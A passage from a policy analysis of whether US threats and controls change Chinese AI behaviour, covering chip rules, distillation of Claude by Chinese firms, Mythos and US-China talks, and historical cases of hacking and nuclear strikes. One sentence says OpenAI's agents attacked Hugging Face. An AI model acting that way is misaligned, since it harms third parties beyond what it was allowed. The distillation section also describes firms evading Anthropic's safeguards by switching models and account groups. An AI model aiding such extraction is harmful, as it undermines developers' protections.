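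Over time, controls could make Chinese developers harder to influence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but that the move to domestic chips could leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions. The consultant Paul Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, Washington will have less leverage to back its threats.

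### Distillation before and after the accusations

American accusations of distillation concerned something Chinese developers could stop doing. Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, the White House followed in April, and three security agencies issued their advisory in September. If the February and April accusations had changed the developers' behaviour, alleged distillation should have fallen in the months that followed.

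Anthropic's own figures suggest the opposite. The table compares the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in its February announcement with the number it reported in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The figures are minimums, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

| Company | February count (period not given) | Later count | Later period | Later daily average |
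|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | None given | None given | Unknown |

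Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation. If that alone explained DeepSeek's increase, DeepSeek would already have sent 12.1 million requests in the period covered by the February count, and Anthropic would have missed nearly 99% of them. Better detection could more easily explain Moonshot's increase, since its later count is only about seven times as high and covers three months.

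Alibaba's traffic also seems to have grown after Anthropic complained about it. In its June letter to two senators, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. Even if all of those took place in May and June, and so are included in the later total, about 122 million remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. But Anthropic could have discovered some of the earlier traffic after writing the letter, which would make the increase look larger than it was.

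Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Part of any increase in traffic could therefore reflect growing customer demand, although Anthropic says both companies also saved exchanges for training.

The September advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI supports the view that distillation continued. It said that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026, after both earlier accusations. But the agencies gave no regular counts, so the advisory does not show whether distillation rose or fell. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that found the practice spreading. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai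 turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples. The papers and patents in the review show how organisations use distillation, but they do not measure how often.

Direct talks produced no clear change either. When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. In January, eight Chinese government agencies had encouraged manufacturers to use distillation, but had not told them to distil American models, which was the use Washington objected to.

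The threatened penalty was also vague and late. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". Anthropic's two largest later counts end in July, so they mostly cover the period before the threat. They are fair evidence that public criticism alone did not stop distillation, but weak evidence about whether sanctions could.

After the September advisory, Anthropic estimated that distillers were getting far less data from Claude and credited its new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the estimate rests on internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will hold.

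A fall in the data that distillers obtain is weak evidence that they want less, since a blocked developer may try another method. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable but gave up when the safeguards degraded its results. It switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's model because employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group.

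The accusations of February and April did not end distillation, and Anthropic's counts suggest that some of the accused companies did more of it afterwards. They might have done even more if nobody had complained. No one has published comparable figures for the months after September. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

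Beijing's threat of countermeasures in September may have had more effect on Washington. When Washington next added Chinese companies to the Entity List, in November, it cited chip diversion and left out DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is consistent with deterrence, but the Trump administration had been reluctant to list Chinese companies since late 2025, so the threat may have made little difference.

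### Mythos and the decision to talk

In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted the discussions about an emergency channel. If the officials are right, a capability gain did more to start talks than several years of diplomatic appeals.

Anthropic did not build Mythos to influence either government, so it was not a signal in the strict sense. That may have made it more persuasive, since a diplomat can exaggerate the dangers of AI to win concessions, while a model that finds serious security flaws is itself evidence of danger. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

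The evidence that Mythos made governments more interested in AI talks is stronger for Washington than for Beijing. Jake Sullivan, who had found the incoming Trump team uninterested in such talks, said in May that this had changed "in the past few weeks". American officials, who were in a position to know, also gave Mythos as the reason at the time, but what they said about Beijing was second-hand. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported greater concern in both countries after the model's release, but concern doesn't always lead to talks.

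The summit is a competing explanation. Trump was about to visit Beijing, and governments preparing for a summit look for something to agree on. An emergency channel was an easy choice because the two countries had discussed AI before and a channel would not limit what either could build. American officials might also have mentioned Mythos to make the talks sound urgent.

Later events are even harder to attribute to Mythos. The two governments agreed in May to hold talks, but the first session didn't take place until September. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching such incidents "very closely". Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies suspected that the slow progress suited both leaders.

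Mythos probably helped persuade the Trump administration to raise the subject in May. No one can show that it persuaded Beijing, and no one has suggested that either government slowed its own developers because of it. Dated drafts of the summit agenda could help show how much Mythos mattered. If the emergency channel was already on the agenda before April, Mythos was at most a reason to take the channel more seriously.

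### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The clearest older case of China responding to an American threat concerns hacking. In April 2015, President Obama authorized sanctions on people and companies that profited from cyberattacks. In late August, the press reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington, and on 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

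In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined what happened next. It reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number of break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to several possible causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations, and in May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. The steepest fall came in the summer of 2015, as the summit approached. That timing fits the sanctions threat better than the earlier causes.

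The count may also overstate the change, because FireEye could only include break-ins it detected, so hackers who became more careful would have seemed less active. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men over a campaign that broke into companies' technology suppliers, which gave access to many victims at once. The US said the campaign began around 2014, so it continued while FireEye's count was falling.

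A month before those charges, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China may have seen less reason to keep a promise it had made to avoid sanctions when the United States was imposing tariffs anyway. Chinese agencies may also have needed two or three years to reorganise and resume work they had never intended to give up. Either way, the threat of sanctions seems to have contributed to a real but temporary reduction.

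Distillation resembles commercial hacking in that Chinese companies allegedly gain from American research without permission. But Beijing publicly agreed in 2015 that commercial hacking was wrong, whereas it calls distillation normal and so can't be expected to enforce a rule against it. Obama was also threatening a state that directly commanded many of the hackers. To stop distillation, Beijing would have to restrain private companies that compete with one another, although it regulates them closely enough to try.

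The other important difference is how the activity is measured. Several security companies tracked Chinese hacking across many victims, and FireEye could report a decline that the American government had reason to dispute. The figures on distillation come mainly from Anthropic, which reports on attacks against itself while changing its defences.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest historical parallel to the sabotage MAIM's supporters expect is the use of force against nuclear weapons programmes. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps built a dataset of attacks on such programmes between 1941 and 2000, along with occasions when a government seriously considered attacking. They then examined how these cases differed from the many in which rivals did nothing.

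They found that attacks were more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged widely, and when the state seeking the weapons was highly autocratic. The results suggest that governments attack when they fear a particular rival and tolerate the same technology in others. This fits how Washington treats Chinese and American developers. The results also fit a record that is less encouraging for MAIM. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, but neither attacked.

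Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses new Iraqi sources. She found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack, which had long been regarded as a model success. The attack did force Iraq onto a slower technical route, but by 1991 the country was close to being able to build a bomb. By a frequently cited estimate, the programme grew from 400 to 7,000 scientists and technicians.

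By contrast, Syria did not visibly rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007, and was soon fighting a civil war. Estimates of how long an attack delays a nuclear program can also vary widely. Within weeks of the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, leaked and official American assessments ranged from a few months to two years.

An attack on an AI project could provoke the same renewed effort. The targeted country's leader would have new evidence that rivals feared AI, and could move the work to hidden or better protected sites. An AI model would also be easier to restore than a reactor, which takes years to rebuild, because developers can keep copies of the model in many places. Replacing thousands of advanced chips would still be slow, especially for China.

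The biggest difference is the target's ability to retaliate. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq and Syria had none, so the decisions not to attack China in the 1960s are probably a better guide than the attack on Osirak. Those decisions are still an imperfect guide, because China had no bomb when Washington considered striking and only a small arsenal when Moscow did in 1969.

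### Games and experiments with officials

War games can show how people might respond to a signal that no government has yet sent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. The facilitators reported that races between teams were destabilising and that good outcomes usually needed international cooperation.

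The game's organisers made these observations without varying one feature at a time, so we cannot infer from them whether a team that announced a red line did better than it would have by staying silent. RAND's exercises on an AGI crisis are similarly limited because RAND studied how participants would advise the United States, not how a real rival would interpret American warnings.

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran one with Israeli legislators, but they asked about military threats in general. No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how officials respond to different versions of an AI red line.

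Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could tell all participants that a rival had objected to their country's next training run, then randomly vary whether the rival named an exact limit and whether it named a penalty. Participants would choose whether to continue, slow down or hide the work. The option to hide it matters because a threat can seem to have stopped work that has only been hidden. Officials might behave more cautiously in a survey than they would with their country's position at stake, and Chinese officials would be difficult to recruit.

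### What would settle it

A convincing real-world test needs a government to state its red line and the penalty in advance. It also needs a consistent record of the rival's conduct before and after. None of the three AI cases meets all these conditions. The chip rules are precise but give Chinese developers no way to gain access by changing their conduct, the distillation accusations came without a definite penalty, and nobody set a red line for Mythos.

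Distillation would be the easiest of the three to test. Washington could announce a date after which any company that uses fraudulent accounts to collect more than a set number of exchanges would go on the Entity List. American developers could give an independent auditor their records from several months before and after that date. The auditor should count attempts as well as successes, since better safeguards can reduce successes even if the threat deters nobody.

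The auditor would also need to compare the companies named in the warning with similar companies that weren't. Suppose attempts by the named companies fall from 100 a day to 50, while attempts by the others fall from 100 to 80. Other causes would probably explain a fall of 20, and the warning the remaining 30. That estimate would be too low if the warning also deterred the unnamed companies, and too high if the named companies began buying their data from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

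The chip rule will provide an earlier test of how data-centre operators respond, but not of how Chinese developers do. Operators that already serve Chinese companies know what they could lose if they miss the February 2027 deadline. Licence applications and customer records could show how many complied, how many dropped their Chinese customers and how many tried to hide them.
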